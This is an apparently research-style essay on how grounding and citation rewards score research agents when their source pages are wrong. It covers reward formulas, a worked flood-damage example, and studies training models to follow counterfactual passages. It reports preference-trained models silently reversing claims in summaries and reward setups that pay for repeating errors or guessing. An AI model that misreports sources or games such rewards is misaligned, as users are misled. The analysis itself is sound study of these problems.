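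Under the policy, editors need a source to add a claim, but they can agree to omit a sourced claim that they know is false. A search-based model could do the same. If a figure on a page conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, that would be a reason to withhold the figure and look for a better source, but the model wouldn't replace it using stored knowledge alone.

MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* credits the community's rules for the accuracy studies have found in Wikipedia's articles. The number of people checking those articles must also have helped, which is one reason the rules may not transfer well to language models. Editors can argue about a source for weeks on a public noticeboard, while a model has to decide during a single search. Wikipedia also forbids editors to combine sources to reach a new conclusion, but people want research agents to do this.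 In *DRNOISE*, no page named the right supplier, so an agent following Wikipedia's rule could not have given the correct answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. This means helping people do what they are trying to do, which is different from being faithful to a source. The value of honesty and transparency is more relevant here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

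OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an earlier revision of the *Model Spec*, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A wrong figure in a document could easily become such a premise if the user bases a question on it. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to draw on reliable sources and describe significant views fairly, which resembles Wikipedia's approach.

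In its current Model Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants and so "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI would rather the model point out what the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. The passage is about people's wishes, not facts, but the same reasoning favours telling the user about an error in a source over silently fixing it.

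*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's equivalent document and shapes the training of its model Claude. It tells Claude to treat instructions found in documents and search results as information, not as orders, and to be open about how confident it is. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so Claude can explain a religious teaching without endorsing it, as long as the context makes this clear. This would also let Claude attribute a claim to a source without asserting it. The document asks for balanced information on contested questions, but it rules out false balance and asks Claude to say plainly what is true where the evidence is clear.

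Both documents therefore lean towards truthfulness, with attribution and balance for disputed matters. They describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models can fall short. In tests by Luo and colleagues, which included models from both companies, most responses didn't mention the conflict.

### Who decides that a source is wrong?

A system that corrects its sources needs a standard for what counts as an error, and its developer sets that standard. If one company's model tells millions of people that a page is wrong about a vaccine or an election, the company may gain more influence over their beliefs than any newspaper has. The model would also make the same errors everywhere. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the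 bodies that judge whether AI is truthful and use them for censorship or propaganda. Strict faithfulness seems to avoid these dangers, because the model only passes on what other people have written.

But repeating sources isn't neutral either. The developer's search and training choices already affect which pages the model retrieves and which it follows when they conflict. If the model repeats one page on a disputed question, the reader gets one side without being told so. Strict faithfulness also shifts some influence from developers to anyone who can fill the search results, including propagandists such as the state-backed sites in NPR's test of false stories.

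Developers can limit their own influence by making corrections visible. If an answer gives the page's claim, the evidence against it and a link to each, readers can disagree with the correction, which they can't do if the system makes it silently. But many readers probably won't open the links, which weakens this safeguard.

Another option is to correct only clear errors and report the disagreement in all other cases, much as Anthropic asks of Claude. The developer would then not have to settle most political arguments, but someone would still have to decide which errors are clear. That can be hard even on mundane questions, such as whether the BBC or the industry site had the right figure for Indian sailors. Reporting both figures would add only a few seconds of reading.

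Published rules help too, because outsiders can compare them with what a model does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* highlights a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Users can override some of the Spec's principles, as Mowshowitz explains, but only OpenAI can set its top-level rules. These limits are fairly weak, because OpenAI revised the Spec at least three times in the year or so after October 2025, and a user can't tell from one answer whether the model followed it. An AI company can also decide internally which sources to trust and which views deserve space, questions that Wikipedia's editors argue about in public.

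## What does a grounding reward pay for when sources are wrong?

A grounding reward measures whether an answer's claims match the source pages, regardless of whether the pages are right. It therefore makes answers more accurate only if claims that match a page are true more often than claims that don't. When pages conflict, the effect depends on how the developer defines support. Under the most direct definition, a model gets full marks whether it repeats an error or reports both sides, but it can lose marks for judging which side is right.

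These conclusions come from working through the scoring formulas. They describe what a reward encourages, and a trained model may behave differently.

### How an answer becomes a score

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, set out a citation reward for a small, open research agent. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the answer into claims and lists the sources that each claim cites.
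2. It collects the cited snippets, which are short extracts returned by the agent's searches, and joins those that belong to the same claim.
3. A judge model rates how well the snippets support the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
4. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. A claim that needs a citation gets 0, and any other uncited claim gets 1.
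5. The judge also checks whether the snippets are relevant to the claim, and a formula combines this with the support rating.
6. The combined scores are averaged over all the claims. This average makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% is the share of citations that point to a real snippet.

None of these steps checks whether the snippet is right.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this reward for another agent and includes the judge's instructions. A claim counts as partly supported if more than half of it matches the snippet, even if a small part contradicts it. Such a claim still gets 0.67 if the snippet is relevant. The reward also rises slightly with the number of different snippets the model cites, up to six, and three copies of one article would presumably count as three.

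Averaging over claims owes much to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured the share of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports. Its definition assumes that pieces of information in the source don't conflict with each other, and the researchers chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because this is mostly true there. Even so, one of the 30 unsupported claims they examined from Perplexity AI came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia, where a table credited the film *Kick* with one award for a debut director while the text claimed several. Rewards for research agents use a similar average on the open web, where conflicts between pages are much more common.

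The citation reward is only part of the training signal in *DR Tulu*. The main part comes from criteria that a language model writes for each question, partly from web search results. If those results contain an error, a criterion can require the answer to repeat it. Shao and colleagues used a search-based model to check whether their criteria were factual, but such a model may well find the same erroneous pages.

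Judges also make mistakes about whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 624 pairs of claims and citations, 115 of which people had to settle because judge models disagreed about support. The calculations below assume a verifier that never makes such mistakes, so any remaining problems come from the rule it applies.

### When does more support mean more truth?

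Let *s* be the share of an answer's claims that its pages support. Let *r* be the share of supported claims that are true, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that are true. The share of all claims that are true is then

$$t = sr + (1 - s)u$$

Suppose an answer has 100 claims and its pages support 70 of them. If 90% of the supported claims and 50% of the unsupported ones are true, the answer has 63 + 15 = 78 true claims. The formula can also be written as

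$$t = u + s(r - u)$$

If *r* and *u* stay fixed, raising *s* therefore helps only when *r* is larger than *u*. The table shows what happens when training raises the supported share from 0.70 to 0.95.

| Pages | Accuracy of supported claims (*r*) | Accuracy of unsupported claims (*u*) | True claims at *s* = 0.70 | True claims at *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reliable | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
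| Often wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.608 |

The reward rises by the same amount in both rows, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell the two rows apart. If the pages support every claim, *t* equals *r*, and the answer is exactly as accurate as the claims it took from its pages. The all-false batches in the experiment by Ben Avraham and colleagues are an extreme case, with *s* about 1 and *r* 0.

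The case in the second row can be common, even though people tend to assume that an unsupported claim is probably false. Figures from the 2026 test of Google's AI Overviews by The New York Times and Oumi imply that 40% of all answers were correct and fully supported by the linked pages, while 51% were correct but not fully supported.

To compare *r* and *u*, we would also need to know how many of the wrong answers were fully supported by their pages. If none were, supported answers were always right and unsupported ones were right 85% of the time. If all were, supported answers were right 82% of the time and unsupported ones were always right. The two rates are equal if 44% of the wrong answers were fully supported. Above that, raising the share of supported answers without changing *r* or *u* would have made the Overviews less accurate. Full support is a strict standard, and these figures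 cover whole answers rather than single claims, but they show that *u* can be high.

The accuracy of unsupported claims also depends on what the writer knows. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent on past replies from human staff. About a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in the knowledge base and records available to the agent. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Staff could often see records that the agent couldn't, so many of their unsupported claims may well have been true. If the agent learned to make such claims without the records, it would be guessing, and its *u* would be much lower.

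Training may also change *r* and *u*, because a model can raise its supported share in several ways. If it has written a true claim that no cited page supports, it could find and cite a page that does, delete the claim, or replace it with a false claim from a page it has already read.

The average also gives the model a reason to write less, or to write about something easier. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding factual precision alone produced shorter and less detailed answers. In one early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore adds terms for detail and for whether a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model:

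$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

Here *F* is the number of claims that pass the check, *T* is the total number of claims, and λ and μ weight the other terms. The last term is 1 if the judge prefers the answer and 0 otherwise. The other terms discourage short and irrelevant answers, but they don't help the checker tell a good page from a bad one.

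### Four definitions of support

Whether a claim counts as supported depends on which pages the verifier consults and how it combines them. There are four simple rules:

- **Cited-page rule:** a claim passes if the page it cites supports it.
- **Any-page rule:** a claim passes if at least one page that the model fetched supports it.
- **Majority rule:** a claim passes if most of the fetched pages support it.
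- **No-contradiction rule:** a claim passes if no fetched page contradicts it.

*DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* use the cited-page rule, with partial credit. Under this rule, a claim with the wrong link fails even if another fetched page supports it.

The reward that Stoianov and colleagues use for their customer-support agent follows the any-page rule. It compares each reply with everything the agent retrieved while producing it. The core of the reward is

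$$p(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where *p* is the share of the reply's claims that the retrieved evidence supports. The coverage score *c* is the share of the staff member's verified claims that the reply includes, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. A fully supported reply that covers none of those claims gets 0.3, and one that covers them all gets 1.

A reply that repeats an outdated rule from the company's knowledge base still counts as supported. But the company can correct its own documents, and the team used unverified staff claims to find gaps in them. Such corrections can raise *r* directly, which a developer can't do for the open web.

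*Chaining the Evidence* combines a looser version of the cited-page rule with a check against a known answer. For each question, a model lists the statements that a complete solution must establish. The judge then pools the text from up to 20 cited pages and counts the statements that this text fully supports and that connect to the final answer. A correct final answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the counted statements, while a wrong one earns nothing regardless of its citations.

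Only the model's final answer has to match the known answer. The people, places or works that the model identifies along the way can differ from the ones the question's creators had in mind. The model could therefore still earn marks for an intermediate step based on a false page if its final answer is right.

Published rewards rarely seem to use a simple majority. The closest is probably the one from Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, which requires independent sources instead of a majority of pages. A judge works through up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

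1. The answer's main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources trace back to at least two independent origins.
4. If the sources conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer says which source holds which view. If the sources agree, it states their consensus without exaggerating or understating it.
6. If the sources conflict, the answer weighs their authority, date and internal consistency.

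An answer scores 0 if it fails the first check, 1/6 if it fails the second, and so on up to 5/6 if it fails the sixth. It scores 1 if it passes every check that applies. Zhao and colleagues say that this score measures grounding, not factual correctness.

An audit of Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao suggests that copied sources are common. It covered 256 responses whose answers an automatic checker had accepted as correct. In 33.2% of them, the main failure was that several cited pages traced back to too few independent origins. Another 12.5% left out a conflict in the retrieved pages. Because the sample contained only answers marked correct, it doesn't show how often copied pages spread errors.

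*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the no-contradiction rule as a binary reward. The models answer from stored knowledge, and the researchers use web pages only to check the answers. Before training, they ran a Google search for each question and saved up to ten pages. During training, software picks the eight passages most similar to the response, and a judge looks for contradictions between them and the response. The reward is 1 if the judge finds none and 0 if it finds even one, however long the answer.

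Under its instructions, the judge doesn't count omissions as errors and allows a response to include information missing from the passages. Chen, Asai and colleagues wanted this leniency so that a model could say "I don't know" when it is unsure. After training, their larger model did so on 55% of the questions in one test. The same leniency keeps the reward from detecting a made-up claim that no page discusses.

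### Three pages say 300, one says 240

Suppose a user asks how many homes a flood damaged, and the model fetches four pages. Three news sites say 300, but all three copied the same early story. The fourth page is an official correction from the local council, which gives 240 without mentioning the news stories. The true figure is 240. In training, the model makes three attempts:

- **Repeating the error:** "The flood damaged 300 homes", citing one of the news sites.
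- **Flagging:** "News reports give 300. The council's correction gives 240", citing a page for each figure.
- **Flagging and judging:** the same two attributed claims, followed by "Of the two figures, 240 is right", without a citation.

Under the cited-page rule, the first attempt makes one claim, which is supported, so it scores 1. The second makes two claims, both supported, and also scores 1. The third makes three claims and scores 2/3, because no page supports its claim about which figure to believe.

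Group Relative Policy Optimization then compares each score with the group's average, which is 8/9:

| Attempt | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the error | 1 | +1/9 |
| Flagging | 1 | +1/9 |
| Flagging and judging | 2/3 | −2/9 |

The reward encourages the first two attempts equally and discourages the third, which is the most useful to the user. Flagging a problem with the source doesn't change the reward, and using judgement about it lowers the reward.

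The true answer, "The flood damaged 240 homes", with a link to the council's page, would also score 1, so the reward doesn't favour it over the answer that says 300. If the council's page had said that the earlier reports were wrong, the model could have cited it for that judgement too. The reward therefore penalises judgements that the model has to make itself because no page states them.

The scores also depend on how the judge treats the uncited sentence. The instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* require a citation for numbers and comparisons but not for a summary of claims that already have citations. "Of the two figures, 240 is right" could fit either description. If the judge treats it as a summary, all three attempts score 1 and the training algorithm learns nothing from the group.

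One unsupported sentence lowers the score less in a long report. If an answer has 100 claims and only the judgement fails, it scores 0.99. Whether the penalty also shrinks depends on the version of the algorithm. The one that Chen, Asai and colleagues use divides each score's difference from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the attempt with the judgement gets about −1.4 and the others about +0.7, whether it scored 2/3 or 0.99. The version in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* doesn't divide, so the penalty shrinks as the report grows. In practice, attempts differ in many other ways, and those differences could easily outweigh one sentence.

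Other parts of a reward can favour flagging by accident. With the same verdicts, the first term of the formula from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gives 1/2 for repeating the error, 2/3 for flagging it, and 1/2 for flagging it with a judgement. The detail term also favours the two flagging answers, which are longer. But this advantage comes from their extra supported claims, so a model could gain as much by repeating the error and adding an unrelated supported fact.

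### The same example under the other rules

The next table shows the share of claims that pass under each of the four rules, for the three attempts and for the plain assertion of 240.

| Answer | Cited-page | Any-page | Majority | No-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asserts 240 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Reports both and says 240 is right | 2/3 | 2/3 or 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

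The any-page rule gives almost the same results as the cited-page rule, except that the judgement might pass without a citation. The council's page supports the judgement if the verifier treats it as a restatement that the flood damaged 240 homes, but no page supports it if the verifier treats it as a comparison of the two sources. The any-page rule can therefore score judgement higher, but it still gives full marks for repeating the error.

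The majority rule does worst in this example. Three of the four pages support 300, so the error passes and the true figure fails. Even the accurate statement that the council's correction gives 240 fails, because only one page contains it. A more careful verifier could check a claim about the council against the council's page alone, and then reporting both figures would score 1. But asserting 300 would still score higher than asserting 240. Counting the three copies as one source would leave one source for each figure, so neither would have a majority.

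A majority is more useful when pages make independent errors. If three pages err independently and each is right 80% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that at least two are right. If all three copied the same story, the chance stays at 80%. Counting pages also gives the council no extra weight, though it would have better information than the news sites.

Only the no-contradiction rule rewards flagging the error more than repeating it. Among the original three attempts, asserting 300 scores 5/9 below the average, reporting both figures scores 4/9 above it, and reporting both and adding the judgement scores 1/9 above it. The attributed claims pass because nothing on the council's page contradicts the claim that news reports give 300, and nothing on the news sites contradicts the claim that the council gives 240. Under the all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues, the attempt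 with the judgement would get 0 because its last sentence contradicts the news sites.

The rule has two serious weaknesses. First, it gives the same reward for "I don't know" as for reporting both figures, so a model that can leave the number out gains nothing by telling the user about the disagreement. Second, it lets copied errors block a claim. Asserting 240 fails because of the three news sites, even though the council has corrected them, and a single false page could likewise block a true claim.

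The verifier's input also has to include the conflicting page. Chen, Asai and colleagues select passages that resemble the response, so if an answer gives the figure as 300, their method could retrieve several copies of the news story but not the council's correction, and the error would pass.

Small changes in the verifier's instructions can change these results. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested rewards based on VeriScore, which automatically checks each claim against search results. Under their instructions, a claim is "inconclusive" if some evidence supports it and other evidence contradicts it. In the flood example, both 300 and 240 would be inconclusive. If the reward counts only supported claims, an answer that asserts either figure scores 0, and one that reports both figures scores 1. If it counts every claim that isn't contradicted, inconclusive claims pass and all four answers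 score 1.

### Rewards that pay for a judgement

The reward from Zhao and colleagues can favor answers that weigh sources, but it doesn't do so with these four pages. An answer that cites the three news sites for 300 passes the second check but fails the third, because the sites share one origin, and scores 1/3. An answer that cites only the council for 240 fails the second check and scores 1/6. The false answer scores higher because it cites more pages. Reporting both figures presumably doesn't help, since the judge stops before it reaches the checks on conflict.

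This changes if an insurers' survey, carried out independently of the council, also gives 240. On a plain reading of the checks, an answer that asserts 240 with both citations and ignores the news reports now scores 1/2. An answer that attributes each figure but doesn't weigh the sources scores 5/6, and one that also explains why the council and the survey are more reliable scores 1. The reward therefore encourages judging between sources only when at least two independent sources support the answer's main claim, and many corrections have only one such source.

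A reward based on a known answer can also reward choosing 240 even when only one page gives it. Under the scheme in *Chaining the Evidence*, if the developer's answer key gives 240, an answer that settles on 300 gets 0 and one that settles on 240 gets at least 0.7. But an answer that reports both figures and chooses neither would presumably also get 0, since it has no final answer to match. The scheme would therefore penalise reporting a conflict without choosing a figure, even when the evidence doesn't justify a choice.

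Its usefulness also depends on the answer key, which most open-ended research questions don't have. If the developer built the key from the news sites, the model would get 0 for trusting the correction.

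## Does training for faithfulness teach models to repeat false pages?

Training a model to follow passages with planted errors usually makes it repeat such errors far more often. Training on accurate passages may have a similar but weaker effect. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant test for research agents, which would compare how often an agent repeats false pages before and after training with a grounding reward.

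### Training on false passages

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who want models to keep up with changing facts by following the page. When a page agrees with the model's stored knowledge, researchers can't tell from the answer which of the two the model used, so they train and test on counterfactual pages.

In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) trained Google's T5 and PaLM models on questions, passages and target answers. If the passage contained an answer, that answer was the target, even when the researchers had replaced the true answer with a false one. If the passage was irrelevant or missing, the target was the answer the model had given before this training. Targets also included a label, such as "(from context)".

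The researchers tested the models on questions that all the untrained models could answer. In one example, an edited passage puts Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones. An untrained T5 model answered "Pink Floyd", and the trained one answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)". The largest PaLM model trained for faithfulness followed false passages 24 times as often as a version trained on conventional data. In the conventional data, the target was always the true answer, even if the passage didn't contain it.

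In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of well-known people and places, then swapped some of the names. In one altered passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. When the question is who is head of state in Moore's country, the reasoning in the "faithful" answer leads to Komšić, and the reasoning in the "stubborn" answer leads to Charles III.

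The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the faithful answer more probable relative to the stubborn one. For a passage and question *x*, a faithful answer *f* and a stubborn answer *s*, it minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(f \mid x)}{\pi_0(f \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the false answer gains probability relative to the true one.

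The table shows how often each model gave the passage's false answer on questions about a single fact. The middle column shows untrained models given a prompt designed to make them follow the passage.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, special prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 74.3% |

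The paper's headline improvements of 35% to 280% are relative increases, averaged over this test and two harder ones. Training on the faithful answers alone raised Qwen2's rate only from 24.0% to 24.8%, so the contrast with the true answer seems to have been important.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes CANOE, a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 questions with passages, half of them counterfactual. For each question, the model being trained wrote its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. It earned one point if the short answer matched the passage's answer and one for correct formatting. It earned a third point if it gave the same short answer when the long answer replaced the passage.

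If a passage says that Super Mario comes from France, a model that answers "France" in both places earns all three points, while one that answers "Japan" earns only the formatting point. A long answer that gives the passage's claim but points out the mistake could also lose a point if reading it leads the model to answer "Japan".

The next table shows the share of answers that contained the passage's answer, before and after training. The last column instead shows the share of true answers when the passages were real search results, which may not contain the answer.

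| Model | Accurate passages | False passages | FaithEval's false passages | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% → 84.9% | 58.2% → 80.9% | 52.0% → 74.6% | 44.8% → 51.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4% → 83.5% | 61.0% → 75.2% | 56.1% → 70.5% | 45.3% → 50.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61.4% → 88.5% | 47.3% → 87.4% | 51.6% → 67.4% | 51.2% → 54.6% |

### What a higher score means

Counterfactual pages contain planted false answers, so a model that becomes more faithful to these pages repeats those answers more often. After Context-DPO training, Qwen2 gave the planted answer about three times as often as before.

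The same readiness helps when the page is right. CANOE's first two tests use the same questions with accurate and false passages, so we can estimate when the training pays off. Let *g* be the gain on accurate passages, *h* the gain on false ones, and *p* the share of passages that are accurate. In the worst case, every additional false answer replaces a true one, and overall accuracy changes by

$$pg - (1 - p)h$$

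The training then improves accuracy if *p* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). For Llama 3 8B, *g* is 25.6 points and *h* is 22.7, so the threshold is 47%. It is 48% for the smaller Qwen model and 60% for the larger one. If most pages are accurate, as they presumably are for ordinary questions, these models will give more true answers after training. Tests with real search results are consistent with this. On a topic where most pages are false, the same training could make the models less accurate.

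### Training on accurate passages

Developers usually train research agents on whatever a search returns, which is mostly accurate. This training could still make a model more likely to follow false pages, because it may learn a general habit of copying.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained models without any false passages, then tested them on false ones. PaLM 62B followed the false passage 15% of the time after conventional training and 52% after training on a cleaner set, in which the passage supported the target answer whenever the passage was relevant. For T5 XXL, the rates were 37% and 69%. These figures compare two kinds of training, not a model before and after training. Only the full method, which included false passages, consistently made models follow them more than they had before this training.

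Si and colleagues tested a version of CANOE in which accurate passages replaced the counterfactual half of the training data. Llama 3 8B's average score on five short-answer tests still rose from 51.9% to 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method. Three of these tests use false passages. If scores on the other two rose as much as they did under the full method, scores on these three rose by about 16 points on average, compared with 24.5 under the full method. Most of the increase in repeating false passages may therefore not have required any false passages in training.

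However, Si and colleagues tested the trained models with the system prompt used in training and the untrained models with different prompts, so part of the gain could come from the prompt.

The effect of training on accurate passages probably depends on whether the model can already answer the questions without them. The model needs a passage to earn the reward only when it can't answer from memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning on many answers a model can already give makes it rely more on stored knowledge. The paper therefore uses the counterfactual passages from Bi and colleagues to train its model to rely on the text it is given. By this reasoning, a grounding reward would encourage more copying from the passage on obscure or recent topics than on familiar ones.

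Reinforcement learning can also teach models not to repeat false pages, if it rewards the true answer. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), a model given false passages answered 8.1% of questions correctly before training and 19.7% after training on a mixture of good and bad passages with a reward for correct answers. This was still below the 25.8% it scored with no passage.

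### Implausible claims, warnings and recall

Models somewhat resist absurd claims before faithfulness training, and the training may weaken that resistance. Training with CANOE made all three of its models accept FaithEval's false claims more often, such as the claim that wood is magnetic.

Context-DPO had the opposite effect on this test. After Si and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B, the model followed false passages 72.9% of the time on open-ended questions, up from 58.2%, but its FaithEval score fell from 52.0% to 37.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. FaithEval is multiple-choice, so a habit learned on open-ended questions may not carry over to it. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the models gave more true answers, because they may have chosen options that were neither true nor supported by the passage.

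None of the three methods encourages a model to warn the user about a conflict. The preferred answers in Context-DPO state the false facts plainly, as steps in an argument. Its main measure counts a response as a success only if it gives the false answer without rejecting it or mentioning the true one. A careful reply such as "the passage names Komšić, but the real head of state is someone else" would therefore fail. The labels used by Li and colleagues come closest to attribution, since "(from context)" at least shows where the answer came from.

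Recall of facts suffers much less. After training, Li and colleagues asked their models the training questions without any passage, to see whether they had memorised the false answers. The largest PaLM model gave a false answer from the training data 0.7% of the time, up from 0.6% before training. A smaller T5 model had the largest increase, from 6.1% to 7.2%. The Context-DPO models' main accuracy score on TruthfulQA, also measured without passages, changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. Si and colleagues found that CANOE preserved accuracy on FaithEval's questions when they removed the passages.

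Training on search tasks can even improve a model's recall of facts. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to search when necessary answered more questions correctly without searching than it did before training.

These methods therefore seem to change which source a model uses while leaving most of its knowledge intact. A model trained this way may repeat a false date from a page but still give the right date when asked without the page.

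### Other training pushes the other way

Companies also train their models to be helpful and avoid harmful content, which can make the models less likely to repeat what a source says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models summarise 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models believe and the other contradicts it.

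The *FaithGap* is the share of faithful summaries for the agreeable documents minus the share for the other documents. A summary that reports the claim and adds a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful. Some open models have saved versions from different stages of training, so the researchers could see when the gap appeared.

| Model | After training on example answers | After preference training |
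|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

Preference training here means direct preference optimization, which Bi and colleagues used to make models follow the page more. The examples used to train these models apparently made them follow it less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 32.3 points but still summarised about two-thirds of the contradictory documents faithfully.

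Much of this resistance was hidden from the reader. On safety-related topics, the share of Tülu 3 70B's summaries that reversed the study's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after preference training. A grounding reward would penalise this misreporting, but a model could recover the reward just by repeating the false claim.

A research agent trained with a grounding reward has usually had earlier training of this kind. A model trained only on counterfactual passages may therefore repeat false pages more readily than a finished product would.

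### Tests on search agents

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares search agents trained by reinforcement learning with the models from which they were trained. The agents were rewarded for exactly matching a known answer, so the reward had no grounding term.

The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages to answer questions that required several steps. For each question, one passage stated the true answer, and the researchers added one, three or eight paraphrases of a false claim. The table shows how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly without the added passages.

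| Model | One false passage | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained by Yang and colleagues | 35.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| Search-R1, trained from Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.3% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by Yang and colleagues | 33.8% | 61.3% | 66.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes agents defer more to repeated claims. Search-R1 fits that conclusion, but their own Qwen agent deferred less than the untrained model when there was only one false passage, and their Llama agent deferred less in every case. The comparison also has two weaknesses. Each agent's deference rate covers only the questions it had answered correctly, so a better agent is tested on a different set of questions. Search-R1 also used its own prompt, while the untrained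 models' prompt allowed them to decline to answer.

Training had a clearer effect on how often the model declined to answer. When the researchers removed the passage with the true answer, untrained Qwen declined 47% of the time, while the trained versions declined 3% to 14% of the time. An exact-match reward gives both a wrong answer and a refusal a score of zero, so a model never scores worse by guessing than by declining.

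The researchers also trained agents with a more elaborate reward that included something close to a grounding term. A correct answer earned 1 point if the agent had retrieved the passage that established it, but only 0.25 if it hadn't. When they removed only this difference, the agent switched to the false answer 31.1% of the time with eight false passages, compared with 32.4% in the matching run with the full reward. That gap is too small to mean much, especially from a single run of each. Unlike with an ordinary grounding reward, a false answer also lost points however well the retrieved passages supported it.

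*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) rewards an agent partly for steps that lead to good evidence. On seven sets of questions, this improved accuracy and, even more, the grounding of correct answers. The grounding measure doesn't include wrong answers copied from wrong pages. *DRNOISE* tested finished agents on false pages but didn't compare them with earlier versions.

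Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared agents rewarded for correct answers with their shared starting model, but they studied citations. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then checked whether the citation moved there. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, and its citation moved from an article about Ledger to the plot of a Batman cartoon. On questions from Google searches, citations moved for 14.0% of the starting model's claims and for 12.8% to 14.7% of the trained agents' claims. The training had no clear effect on citations, which suggests that any effect of a grounding reward needs to be tested separately.

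### Other reasons a model repeats a page

A model that repeats a false page may simply be following instructions. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told a small Llama model to answer only from three supplied passages or reply that there wasn't enough information. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. When given the strict prompt and three true but irrelevant passages, it declined all 147 times. Fasolino had not trained the model to follow pages, but the prompt was enough to stop it from using what it knew. The test used only 37 different questions.

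Bi and colleagues also found that, for Qwen2, the special prompt alone produced about two-thirds of the increase that training did, although it had no such effect for Llama 3. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a system with one mode for finding the truth and another for keeping strictly to the text. Removing the information about which mode applied made the system worse at both tasks, so no fixed preference for the page or for stored knowledge suited both. A study that uses only a strict prompt therefore can't show whether a model has come to trust pages more or to follow instructions more closely.

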